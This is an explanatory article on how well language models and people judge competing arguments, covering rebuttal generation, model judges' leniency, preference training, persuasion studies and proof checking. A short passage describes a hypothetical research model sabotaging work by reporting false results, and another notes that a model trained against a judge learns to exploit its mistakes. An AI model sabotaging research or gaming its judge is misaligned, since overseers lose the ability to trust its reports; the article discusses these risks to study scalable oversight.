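# Judging which of two competing arguments is stronger: language models as arguers, people and machines as judges

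## Arguing and judging as two separate tasks

Judging an argument means deciding how well it supports its conclusion or how much it weakens someone else's. Examiners do this when they mark philosophy essays, and referees do it when they review journal papers. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write an objection to almost any statement within seconds, but a person or a machine still has to decide whether the objection succeeds. Researchers therefore study how well the models can judge arguments, how to check their verdicts, and which parts of the work people have to do.

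### The case of Aunt Dahlia

A small example shows how far writing an objection and judging one can come apart. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected several hundred short texts that argue for something, gathered objections to them, and scored each objection by hand. One of the texts concerns the is–ought gap, the thesis (usually traced to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume) that nobody can derive a statement about what ought to be from statements about what is. The text purports to do exactly that. In paraphrase:

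1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is logically valid, so if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Premise 1 is a fact about somebody's mind, and premise 2 looks like a fact about how reliable that person is. The conclusion is a moral claim, so an "ought" appears to follow from two facts.

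Two of the objections in the dataset open with nearly the same words. According to both, the argument is valid but doesn't bridge the gap, because one of its premises is already moral. In one objection that premise is Premise 1, because it contains the word "ought", and in the other it is Premise 2. Three experts scored both objections from 0 to 1. For overall quality, they gave the objection to Premise 1 scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the objection to Premise 2 scores of 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2025, gave the objection to Premise 1 a score of 0.9.

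The experts are right. Premise 1 reports a belief without endorsing it. A geographer can accept the statement "Aunt Dahlia believes that the Earth is flat" without thinking that the Earth is flat. In the same way, a person who thinks that nobody has any moral duties can accept Premise 1, because it contains the word "ought" but does not assert that anybody ought to do anything.

Someone who accepts Premise 1 but holds that Bertie has no duty to marry Madeline must reject Premise 2 on moral grounds, because on their view at least one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is false. Given what Aunt Dahlia believes, asserting Premise 2 therefore means taking a side on Bertie's duties. The premise includes the rule that whenever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do something, we ought to do it, and the conclusion gets its moral content from that rule.

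Claude Opus 4 came close to this in its written reasoning. It noted that Premise 1 describes what someone believes, which is the reason the objection fails. But it then wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content", likened this to a well-known fallacy, and gave the objection full marks for correctness, though none of the experts had scored it above 0.2. Cooper and colleagues count this case among the model's largest mistakes on the dataset, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. They do consider it a typical kind of mistake, in which the model reaches a wrong verdict after very little reasoning. Adding worked examples to the instructions made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some, but not all, of these failures.

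Drucker and Mahowald (2026) found the same leniency on a larger scale in *The Counterexample Game*. Over thousands of rounds, models attacked proposed definitions of 20 concepts with counterexamples and then repaired the definitions. Human experts and a model judge both rejected many of the counterexamples, but the model judge accepted roughly twice as many as the experts. The judge and the experts agreed moderately well on individual counterexamples, so the judge's verdicts were not random.

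### Positions, rebuttals and questions without an answer key

The *position* is the statement or argument under attack, here the Aunt Dahlia argument. A *rebuttal* is an argument against the position; Cooper and colleagues call it a "critique". The *judge* is the person or model that scores a rebuttal or picks the better of two. *Ground truth* is a known correct answer that a verdict can be checked against, such as the answer key to an arithmetic test.

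The Aunt Dahlia argument has no answer key. It bears on what Cooper and colleagues call a *conceptual question*, which is roughly a question with no ground truth accessible in practice and no widely accepted method for settling it, but on which people can still make progress by weighing arguments. Free will, consciousness and most of ethics raise such questions. Whether a given chemical causes cancer is not a conceptual question, even if the answer is hard to find, because people agree on what would count as finding out. Many practical topics are mixtures. In the design of voting systems, for example, mathematicians can prove that a set of requirements is contradictory, but which requirements a voting rule should meet is a conceptual question.

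The history of the example shows that a rebuttal can be good without settling the question. Maitzen (1998), in *Closing the 'Is-Ought' Gap*, discusses a very similar argument that the philosopher Toomas Karmo published in 1988: everything Alfie says is true; Alfie says that everyone ought to be sincere; therefore everyone ought to be sincere. (Nelson (2007), who independently came up with a similar argument, reports in *More Bad News for the Logical Autonomy of Ethics* that Karmo credited his to Danny Mond.) Karmo's reply closely resembles the rebuttal that the experts rewarded. He argues that if Alfie has in fact made a moral claim, anyone who accepts that everything Alfie says is true takes on a moral commitment, knowingly or not.

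Karmo also defended a broader thesis, that no valid argument with true, non-ethical premises can have an ethical conclusion. Maitzen rejects this and offers a counterexample with two premises. The first is that some ethical statements are true. The second is that either no ethical statement is true or torturing babies just for fun is wrong. It follows that torturing babies just for fun is wrong. Maitzen contends that neither premise is ethical. The first is about ethics but doesn't call any particular thing right or wrong. The second would be true even in a world without moral truths, so it cannot be a moral truth there. Nelson also argues against Karmo. Both criticisms concern Karmo's general account of what makes a sentence ethical, so a reader could accept them and still agree with the experts about Aunt Dahlia. Philosophers continue to dispute whether an "ought" can follow from an "is",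 but that doesn't make the objection to Premise 1 a good one.

### Rating, comparing and concluding

Judging an argument can mean several things, including *rating* a rebuttal on a scale, as the experts did, and *comparing* two rebuttals to decide which is stronger. If Claude Opus 4 had given 0.95 to the objection to Premise 2, it would have ranked the two rebuttals correctly but still rated a worthless objection as excellent.

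Cooper and colleagues therefore test model judges in both ways. A judge's general harshness or leniency does not affect its score on comparisons, and the researchers weight each mistake by the gap between the human scores. If an expert gave two rebuttals 0.45 and 0.43, a model that reverses them loses only 0.02, which is sensible because so small a gap may be mostly noise. Reversing the two Aunt Dahlia rebuttals would lose the model a full point on the scores of Emery Cooper, the dataset's main rater. But comparisons do not measure absolute quality. Anyone who wants to know whether a model has produced even one strong rebuttal needs ratings, and needs a 0.9 from the judge to mean about what it means to an expert.

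Deciding which *conclusion* is true is yet another task, and on conceptual questions usually a harder one. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who defends utilitarianism, roughly the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Bob might answer with cases where our moral intuitions seem to depend on more than consequences, such as whether one may kill one person to save five. Or he might point out that the theory has problems when the amounts of well-being are infinite. Both are sensible rebuttals to a bare statement of the theory. But if Alice has limited her claim to finite cases, the point about infinities becomes nearly irrelevant, and a judge can see this without a view on whether utilitarianism is true.

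Some evidence suggests that expert judges can assess the strength of an argument separately from whether its conclusion is correct. Cooper and colleagues report a test in which several experts rated the same rebuttals and then discussed their differences. The raters agreed closely on the strength of one rebuttal even though they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct. This separation isn't possible when a position rests entirely on one contested view, such as the existence of God, and the rebuttal simply denies that view, because a judge can't score the rebuttal without taking a side.

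### How a verdict becomes a training reward

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers first train it to predict enormous amounts of existing writing by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities. At that stage, the model only continues the text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this stage. Given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an act of Congress on internet gambling and notes on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

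Much of that further training runs on verdicts. In the standard recipe, which Lambert describes step by step, developers show people several answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every answer a single number r, and a common formula turns the numbers for answers A and B into a probability that a person will prefer A:

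P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point higher than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. If A scores three points higher, the prediction rises to about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring text more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

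*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, covers variants that train directly on the preferences without a separate reward model, use feedback from an AI system, or replace the judge with an automatic check where the task allows one, as in mathematics. Conceptual questions have no such check, so the judge's verdict has to serve as the training signal.

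Lambert points out that the preferred answer in preference training only has to be better than the alternatives, so it can still be incorrect. The procedure also doesn't correct a judge's systematic errors. If Claude Opus 4 had been the judge in a training run on rebuttals, the objection to Premise 1 would have earned nearly the maximum reward, and the model in training would have learned to write more objections like it.

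### Work that people cannot easily check

Work that AI systems do on people's behalf and that nobody can readily verify is a larger worry than bad philosophy essays. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that does research inside an AI company. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a sealed-off data centre, does what would take people one to two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. They examine the danger that the model sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. Somebody has to decide whether to believe the paper, and reading it carefully may not be enough if the model is better at the subject than its readers.

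Scalable oversight is the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and time. One proposal is debate, in which a second model attacks the first model's answer, a human judge decides which model is right, and both are rewarded accordingly. Researchers hope that honest answers will win more often, so that training favours honesty. Debate can make the judge's job easier, but it still depends on the judge. One of the assumptions Buhl and colleagues list is that the human input (or a simulation of it) rewards correct answers reliably enough.

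Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that AI safety research faces the same difficulty. Training depends on reliable feedback, so models tend to be worse at tasks that nobody can verify by experiment or proof, and much of the thinking about how to govern and align AI consists of such tasks. If models are to help with it, somebody must be able to tell their good arguments from their bad ones.

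### The claim under test

A natural division of labour is that models can write the rebuttals but people must evaluate them. The Aunt Dahlia dataset was made in roughly this way. Cooper and colleagues had models write large numbers of rebuttals and had their best model judges score them. They kept many on which the judges disagreed and some that the judges had rated highly, selected from these by hand, and then rated the selection themselves, which took about 5 to 15 minutes each for short texts. Models wrote 478 of the 951 rated rebuttals. These were disproportionately weak, but they do not fairly measure what models can write, because the researchers had picked many of them for being hard to judge.

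Lambert describes a core intuition behind preference training: both people and AI models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. If this holds for arguments too, a model that can write a decent rebuttal should have little trouble recognising one, and human judges will be needed only temporarily. Claude Opus 4's verdict on Premise 1 is a reason to doubt this, but it is a single verdict by a 2025 model.

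People might be needed as judges for two reasons. The first is that they may judge better than models. This still had some support as of August 2026, when the best models scored below Cooper and colleagues' estimate for an ideal judge on LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), the enlarged version of the dataset, with 1,461 rebuttals. Better models could remove this reason. The second reason is that, without ground truth, human ratings are the only standard available. A top score on LMCA means agreement with the experts who rated it, so a higher-scoring model would not settle who should check those experts or rate future arguments.

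## How a language model produces a rebuttal

To get a rebuttal from a language model, a user pastes in an argument and adds an instruction such as "write the strongest objection to this argument". The model then generates the rebuttal one word or part of a word at a time, with some randomness in each selection, so the same prompt usually produces a somewhat different rebuttal each time.

This process doesn't force the model to work out what a position assumes before attacking it. Experienced debaters do roughly that, listing the premises, including unstated ones, and choosing a target before they write. Researchers have tried to make models follow the same steps. Here is an invented position as an example: "The city library should abolish fines for late books. Fines put some poor readers off borrowing, and a public library should serve everyone."

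| Step | What it could yield |
|---|---|
| List the stated premises | Fines put some poor readers off borrowing. A public library should serve everyone. |
| Reconstruct unstated premises | Most people would return books on time without fines. The library can't help poor readers without abolishing fines for everyone. |
| Choose a target | The second unstated premise, because the argument needs it and gives no reason for it. |
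| Retrieve evidence (optional) | Reports from libraries that exempt people on low incomes. |
| Write the attack | "The library could exempt readers on low incomes and keep fines for everyone else. That would help the readers in question and still give most people a reason to return books." |

This rebuttal attacks the inference, so someone who accepts it can still accept both stated premises while rejecting the conclusion. A rebuttal can also attack a stated premise, for example by arguing that poor readers stay away because of the opening hours. Or it can attack the conclusion directly, by arguing that without fines, people on waiting lists would wait longer. A model told only to object might produce any of these three kinds of rebuttal.

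### Finding something to attack

Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, tested a skill close to choosing which part of an argument to rebut. They asked models for critical questions, which expose an argument's assumptions. The idea comes from the philosopher Douglas Walton and others, who catalogued common types of argument and the questions to ask about each. Someone who skips sunscreen today because they were fine without it yesterday is relying on an analogy, so we should ask whether today's weather will be similar. If they skip it because Dr. Smith said so, we should ask whether Dr. Smith knows about skin care.

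Eleven models each wrote three questions about each of 34 real passages, from sources such as political debates and online discussions. A question counted as useful if its answer could challenge one of the passage's arguments. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged just under 57% useful questions. This is probably a slight underestimate, because the automatic scoring missed some useful questions that were unlike any people had already labelled. Earlier work by the same researchers had found that models' bad questions were often too general, brought in ideas not in the text, or merely tested reading comprehension. Two of the eleven models relied heavily on templates, such as asking what evidence the speaker provides for some claim. That question fits almost any argument, so its value depends on whether the claim is doubtful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used a similar template but chose better claims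 to question.

### One prompt or several

Ozaki, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025) examined in *LLM DEBATE OPPONENT* whether models write better rebuttals when they go through a debater's steps one at a time. They were building a practice opponent for students, and middle-school debaters had beaten their early version, which ran on GPT-3.5. They wanted the model to challenge premises that are unstated but critical. For example, if someone argues for abolishing homework because it cuts into free time, a strong reply challenges the hidden assumption that free time is more productive than homework.

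One study compared seven ways of prompting a model to write a rebuttal. The longest pipeline used three prompts: the first had the model list stated and unstated premises, the second had it choose one using written criteria for what makes a premise critical, and the third had it write the rebuttal. Two shorter pipelines considered only stated premises, one with the criteria and one without. Each pipeline also had a version that combined its instructions into a single prompt. The seventh method was a plain request for a rebuttal. Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B) generated rebuttals to positions on 100 debate topics.

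The simple request ranked above all three pipelines. When debate experts and GPT-4o ranked 40 samples, it reached the top positions for overall strength 81% of the time, compared with 70% for the longest pipeline and 48% for the weakest. When GPT-4o ranked all 100 samples, the gap between the simple request and the longest pipeline was smaller, at 76% to 73%. Among the single-prompt methods, however, the prompt that mentioned unstated premises and included the criteria reached the top positions 65% of the time, compared with 53% for the simple request.

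Telling the model what to look for helped, but splitting the work into separate prompts did not. Ozaki and colleagues suggest that mistakes in an early step carry over into later ones, and that choosing a premise to attack is hard in itself. In their earlier study, experts agreed with 79% of the premises that GPT-4 picked as good targets, while a baseline that always gave the most common answer scored 62%. If a pipeline targets "a public library should serve everyone", the last step has to attack a claim that hardly anybody doubts. These results are fairly noisy. The experts agreed only weakly with each other's rankings (0.30 to 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the expert figures cover only the three pipelines and the simple request.

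### Adding evidence

A model can also search for facts before it writes. In *Dynamic Knowledge Integration for Evidence-Driven Counter-Argument Generation with Large Language Models*, Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri (2025) built a dataset of 150 arguments with replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Their system generated five search queries that questioned an argument's key points. It then gave the model the search results, about 5,500 words on average, and asked for a rebuttal of at most three sentences. They tested a large model (Command R+) and a small one (Mistral 7B), each with and without the search.

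Crowdworkers rated a sample of 75 rebuttals from 1 to 3 on five qualities, including factuality, persuasiveness and how clearly the rebuttal opposed the argument. The versions with search results scored highest overall. But Command R+ without search opposed the arguments most clearly and was among the best on factuality, so a large model may already contain much of the information a search would find. By a measure of text similarity, Command R+ used the search results in 82% of its rebuttals and Mistral in only 51%. On controversial topics, the models often began by acknowledging the other side, despite instructions not to, which left little room for facts. The raters tended to prefer these rebuttals to ones that started with the evidence.

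The human-written replies in this study came from Reddit posts that averaged 30 sentences. A model summarised the posts, and the researchers edited the summaries down to three sentences. These replies came last, but because they were so heavily condensed, the result is weak evidence of how well people argue.

Simple retrieval can even hurt. *R-Debater* (2025) reports a test in which 20 members of a university debating society compared debate statements from four systems. They preferred the statement from R-Debater, an elaborate retrieval system, 76% of the time. They chose Agent4Debate, another debate system, 16% of the time and a plain model 8%. They never chose the system with basic retrieval. Unlike in Ozaki and colleagues' study, elaborate systems beat the plain model. The difference may come from the task, since a statement in a running debate needs more planning and material than a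 short rebuttal.

### How model arguments compare with human ones

Early chatbots argued worse than people. In *Auditing Counterfire*, Verma, Jaidka and Churina (2024) collected 32,000 rebuttals to ChangeMyView posts, nearly all from models of the GPT-3.5 generation. In about 10% of cases, one of these models, Google's PaLM 2, argued for the opinion it was supposed to attack. GPT-3.5 wrote the best model rebuttals, but readers in a survey of 1,879 people preferred the human ones. The human rebuttals made fewer claims and were more specific and less polite.

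*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) found that small open models still had clear weaknesses in writing rebuttals. Three annotators rated the models' rebuttals to 50 arguments on a scale from 1 to 5. The best model, which had 22 billion parameters and was trained on this task, averaged 3.5 for countering the argument but only 2.7 for relevance. Models trained only on other argumentation tasks scored lower, and were slightly better at taking the opposing side than at giving good reasons for it.

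Most other comparisons measure persuasion, meaning how far an argument moves its readers, rather than how sound it is. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared messages from models and people, and found almost no difference (0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). But the results varied a lot between studies, and about three quarters of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance, so models or people could still have a large advantage in some settings.

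In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or a language model, and rated it again. They weren't told which they were talking to. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the models moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters. The models' lead was 5.9 points over professional canvassers and 8.2 over ordinary crowdworkers. Among participants who had opposed the proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to a model,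 compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

Much of this lead seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. The lead disappeared when the researchers held the models to human length and speed and compared them with the debaters, who had by then trained against the AI for another eight hours (a difference of 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

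The result at equal length is more informative for someone who wants one good rebuttal. It suggests that models can write short arguments about as persuasive as those of top debaters, though it doesn't show that the models' arguments or the debaters' would survive an expert's scrutiny.

### Typical faults

The scoring guide that Cooper and colleagues wrote for their raters describes several faults that experts keep finding when they scrutinise model-written rebuttals. One is fluent text with no specific objection in it. The guide's example is the complaint that a position "doesn't engage with the nuanced complexities of the issue", which counts as padding unless the rebuttal names the complexities and explains why they matter. Against the library argument, a model might write that the proposal "overlooks the complex realities of library funding", but much the same could be said of any proposal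 that costs money. Similarly, a rebuttal whose only point is that a policy could have downsides should usually score zero for strength, because anyone who favours a policy already knows that.

Other rebuttals are directed against a stronger claim than the one in the position. In the guide's example, the position is that an AI agent's ability to remember everything makes it *potentially* very dangerous. The rebuttal is that this ability doesn't *necessarily* make an agent dangerous, with a description of a harmless agent that remembers a lot. This may well refute the claim that all such agents are dangerous, but that claim isn't part of the position, which is almost as strong without it. The library argument is only that fines put *some* poor readers off, so a model would make the same mistake if it answered that many poor readers borrow books and pay their fines without complaint.

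Models also sometimes make a correct point "by accident", as Cooper and colleagues put it, and then write something that shows they didn't understand it. Suppose a model writes, "The library could exempt poor readers instead of abolishing fines. For example, it could stop fining anyone for a year and see whether borrowing goes up." The first sentence is the good rebuttal from the table. The second describes abolishing fines for everybody, which is what the position proposes.

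Under the guide, a wrong example usually makes a rebuttal less correct but doesn't affect its strength, unless the example changes what the original point means. The raters disagreed about a case of this kind. Cooper and colleagues note that people can easily read a simple, obvious point into a vague text, so a rater who already has the right objection in mind may credit the model with it.

### Many candidates, one choice

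One remedy for unreliable writing is to generate more rebuttals. If each rebuttal independently has a 10% chance of being good, a batch of 20 has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of containing at least one good one. Each one takes little compute, so a user could generate hundreds.

But the samples aren't independent, because models tend to repeat themselves and each other. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared opinion essays by people and by five models on 195 questions from a New York Times debate series. Of the human essays' main arguments, 65% were unique within their debate, compared with 3% for the models. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models said essentially that people should keep the hygiene that prevents disease and drop the neurotic pursuit of sterility. The nine human writers also discussed topics such as cultural differences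 and the religious meaning of purification rituals.

Asking each model for a varied set of essays helped. A typical model then found about half of the distinct human arguments, and the five together found 74%, including nearly all those that several people had made but only 68% of those that a single person had made. If rebuttals are like these essays, a hundred samples from one prompt may contain only a few different objections, and it is better to ask explicitly for different ones and to use several models. But the best rebuttal in a more varied set won't necessarily be stronger. Kim and colleagues warn that a distinctive argument isn't necessarily a better one, and all six automatic evaluators they tried, including a model judge of argument quality, tended to prefer essays with common arguments to essays with unique ones. That preference may reflect a bias towards widely held views rather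 than weakness in the rarer arguments.

Picking at random from the 20 candidates brings the chance of a good rebuttal back down to 10%, so someone or something has to compare them. A poor judge can let through even gross failures. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), a report on an entry in a competition for debating systems, describes a reply that argued for the user's side instead of against it. Six leading models, acting as judges, passed the reply on all four criteria, although the competition's human annotators failed it on every one.

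## Why skill at arguing does not bring skill at judging

Generating many rebuttals and keeping the best one helps only if choosing is easier than writing, as it is for many tasks. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes many trial divisions, but confirming that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives a similar reason for expecting language models to check reasoning more easily than they produce it. The writer has to discover a whole chain of deductions, while the checker only has to confirm that each step follows. Most studies find that checking is easier, according to *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), and developers rely on this when they have a model generate many answers and discard the bad ones.

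The expectation depends on having a quick and reliable check. Multiplying proposed factors is such a check, because it takes the same few steps no matter who proposed them or how eloquently.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a formal language for mathematics. Each step of a proof in Lean must follow fixed rules, so a program can check the proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how one AI system, AxiomProver, uses Lean. Researchers enter a problem in ordinary language, the model translates it into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker verifies every step.

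This arrangement makes it safe to generate attempts on a huge scale. In September 2026, an OpenAI system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that found the proof, and that they exchanged 2.7 million messages. They needed about 88 hours, and a second model took another 17 to write the proof in Lean and verify it. Nobody had to read the messages to know that the proof was valid, and the number of failed attempts didn't matter, because Lean's checker rejects invalid proofs.

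People still had to judge whether the computer had checked the right theorem. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report on another of OpenAI's proofs, about a theory that describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. They formed a committee of five experts to review the proof, and they consider checking that the formal theorem matches the announced result the hard part for such a problem. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues had been comparing the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics before the committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the proof, a fault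 that proof checkers do not detect.

The Navier–Stokes proof raises a similar issue. It concerns a fluid at rest that a smooth outside force sets in motion. This counts as an answer under the official statement of the problem, but someone who wants to know whether a fluid can break down without any outside force needs a different theorem. They can't use Lean to decide which of the two theorems they should care about.

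### Why ordinary arguments have no such check

The Aunt Dahlia argument is valid, so it would pass a proof checker such as Lean. The two rebuttals disagree about which premise makes a moral claim, and Lean has no rule for deciding that. Somebody could add a definition of "moral claim" for Lean to apply, but Karmo, Maitzen and Nelson disagree about what the definition should be, so adding one would not settle their dispute.

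Practical arguments have the same problem. One rebuttal to the library argument was that the library could exempt readers on low incomes and keep fines for everyone else. The strength of this rebuttal depends partly on whether those readers would apply for the exemption. Some might find it humiliating to prove their income at the desk, and stay away as they did because of the fines. A judge who thinks of this has a reply to the rebuttal, and must then decide how good that reply is. So checking an argument often means producing more arguments, which takes much the same skill as writing the rebuttal did.

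A writer can also make an argument harder to check. Cooper and colleagues mention the problem of obfuscated arguments, which are so tangled that a judge can't find the mistake in them. This is partly why they had their raters score clarity.

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, used a formal theory of persuasion to determine which side had logically won a free-text debate. They ran 192 debates between people and models on a British political topic, and crowdworkers made 9,702 comparisons of how persuasive the debaters were. The models dominated the crowdworkers' ranking but did substantially worse under the formal rules, where people remained competitive. Letting models look up information or work in teams widened the gap between the two measures. This is good evidence that sounding persuasive and arguing well by a formal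 standard are different skills. But these rules mainly concern how claims support and attack each other. They don't show whether a premise is plausible, so a formal win in a debate establishes much less than a proof in Lean does.

### What a rebuttal's existence is worth

Two calculations show how much depends on the judge. The numbers in both are invented for illustration.

Suppose that a model can write a presentable rebuttal to every false position and to 99% of true ones. A reader who learns that a rebuttal exists should multiply the odds that the position is false by

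1.00 / 0.99 ≈ 1.01

A reader who started at 50% should now be only about 50.3% confident that the position is false, because the model would very probably have written a rebuttal even if the position were true.

Now suppose that a judge reads the rebuttals and passes those against 80% of the false positions and 20% of the true ones. When this judge passes a rebuttal, the odds that the position is false go up by a factor of

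0.80 / 0.20 = 4

If the judge accepts the rebuttal, the reader's confidence that it is correct rises from 50% to 80%. If the judge rejects it, that confidence falls to 20%. This judge makes plenty of mistakes, but the reader still gets nearly all of the information from the verdict. A better writer wouldn't change this much, since it could write better rebuttals to true positions as well as false ones.

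The second calculation concerns a judge who sees many rebuttals. Suppose that a position has no sound rebuttal, that a model writes 20 unsound ones, and that the judge wrongly passes each with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others. The probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

Generating 20 candidates raises the chance that at least one is sound, but it also raises the chance that the judge passes an unsound one. To keep that risk to 5%, the judge could wrongly pass only about one unsound rebuttal in 390. A proof checker is easily that reliable, which is why OpenAI could run thousands of agents at once.

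In practice, a judge's mistakes are not independent. A judge who thinks that Premise 1 of the Aunt Dahlia argument makes a moral claim will probably pass every rebuttal that says it does. In the extreme case, where the judge passes either all 20 rebuttals or none, the risk stays at 10%, but when the judge fails, all 20 rebuttals appear to succeed. The risk also changes if a developer trains a model against the judge, because the model learns which mistakes the judge makes.

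### Models that could answer but misjudged

The *generation-evaluation gap* is the difference between how well a system produces answers or arguments and how well it judges them. Several early studies found that models were surprisingly weak at judging. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language tasks, such as continuing a conversation or summarising a text. For each task, the models both wrote an answer and picked the correct answer from a list. On 10 of the tasks, at least one model did better than people at writing but worse at picking. On 7 of those, both models did.

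The choice of wrong options greatly affected how accurate the models were. In one summarising task, GPT-4 always picked the right summary when the alternatives were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. People stayed consistently accurate. Choosing between two rebuttals that differ only in which premise they attack is closer to the hard version of this task. West and colleagues suggest that models learn to write like experts by imitating what experts write, which doesn't require them to understand it as a person would have to. Their result compares models with people, though, so a model that writes better than people and picks worse than people may still be better at picking than at writing.

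*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Kim et al., 2024) compared how well the same models answer questions and judge answers. Three models answered 905 trivia questions and then judged, without an answer key, whether other models' answers were correct.

| Model | Answered correctly | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 62% |
| PaLM 2 | 66% | 70% |

The shortfall of the two GPT models came mostly from judging the answers of Vicuna-13b, a weak model that was often wrong. They judged the other models' answers about as well as they answered the questions. But even on questions the judges had answered correctly, their verdicts were right only 80–90% of the time, although knowing the answer should have made judging trivial. GPT-4 did not mark about 8% of its own correct answers as correct.

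In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) measured how often models give inconsistent responses like these. In some tasks, the researchers asked a model for a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, then asked it which was correct. GPT-4's responses were consistent 76% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Consistency was 95% on factual questions but only 52% on a task in which the model had to write text reflecting a given person's beliefs, such as those of a gun control advocate, and then identify whose beliefs the text expressed. When two responses are inconsistent, either could be wrong, so these figures don't measure judging alone.

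All of these models are several generations old. The results show that a model can produce a correct answer and then misjudge it, but they don't show how often the leading models of late 2026 do this.

### Results in the other direction

More recent work on factual knowledge finds the usual order, in which checking is easier than producing. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained models from four open families on invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that doesn't exist. The models consistently learned to confirm a fact before they could state it, and when they later trained on other material, they lost the ability to state it before they lost the ability to confirm it. GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern on real facts. When asked for the final scores of NBA games from around 2013, it was right half the time, but it accepted the correct score 80% of the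 time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

Yes-or-no questions about facts are easier because the question already contains the candidate answer and the model only has to recognise it. Recognition helps less with a rebuttal the model may never have seen. Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual gaps from computational ones, as with proofs and puzzles, and aesthetic ones, as when people recognise great prose that they couldn't write. Judging an argument doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups.

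They also found that when they replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models stated only the new version but still confirmed both. So a model can give one consistent answer when writing but accept two incompatible answers when judging. More reasoning didn't close the gap between the two abilities in the commercial models they tested.

A different challenge is that, in one study, the models that wrote better responses were generally also better judges. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) ranked 15 models by how well they responded to users' requests and by how well they judged other models' responses. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.84 on one set of requests and 0.97 on another, where 1 means identical rankings. Some of this correlation may come from using GPT-4o as the standard for both rankings, since a model with similar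 preferences would do well on both. The study also had to drop more than half of the comparisons because GPT-4o changed its verdict when the order of the responses was swapped. But GPT-4o's preferences can't explain all of the correlation, because a benchmark based only on judging, combined with a separate test of following instructions, closely matched human users' ranking of 23 models.

This correlation across models is compatible with a gap between writing skill and judging skill within each model. The best writer in a group of models may also be the best judge in the group and still make too many mistakes for the job. The correlation does rule out the stronger claim that the two skills are unrelated.

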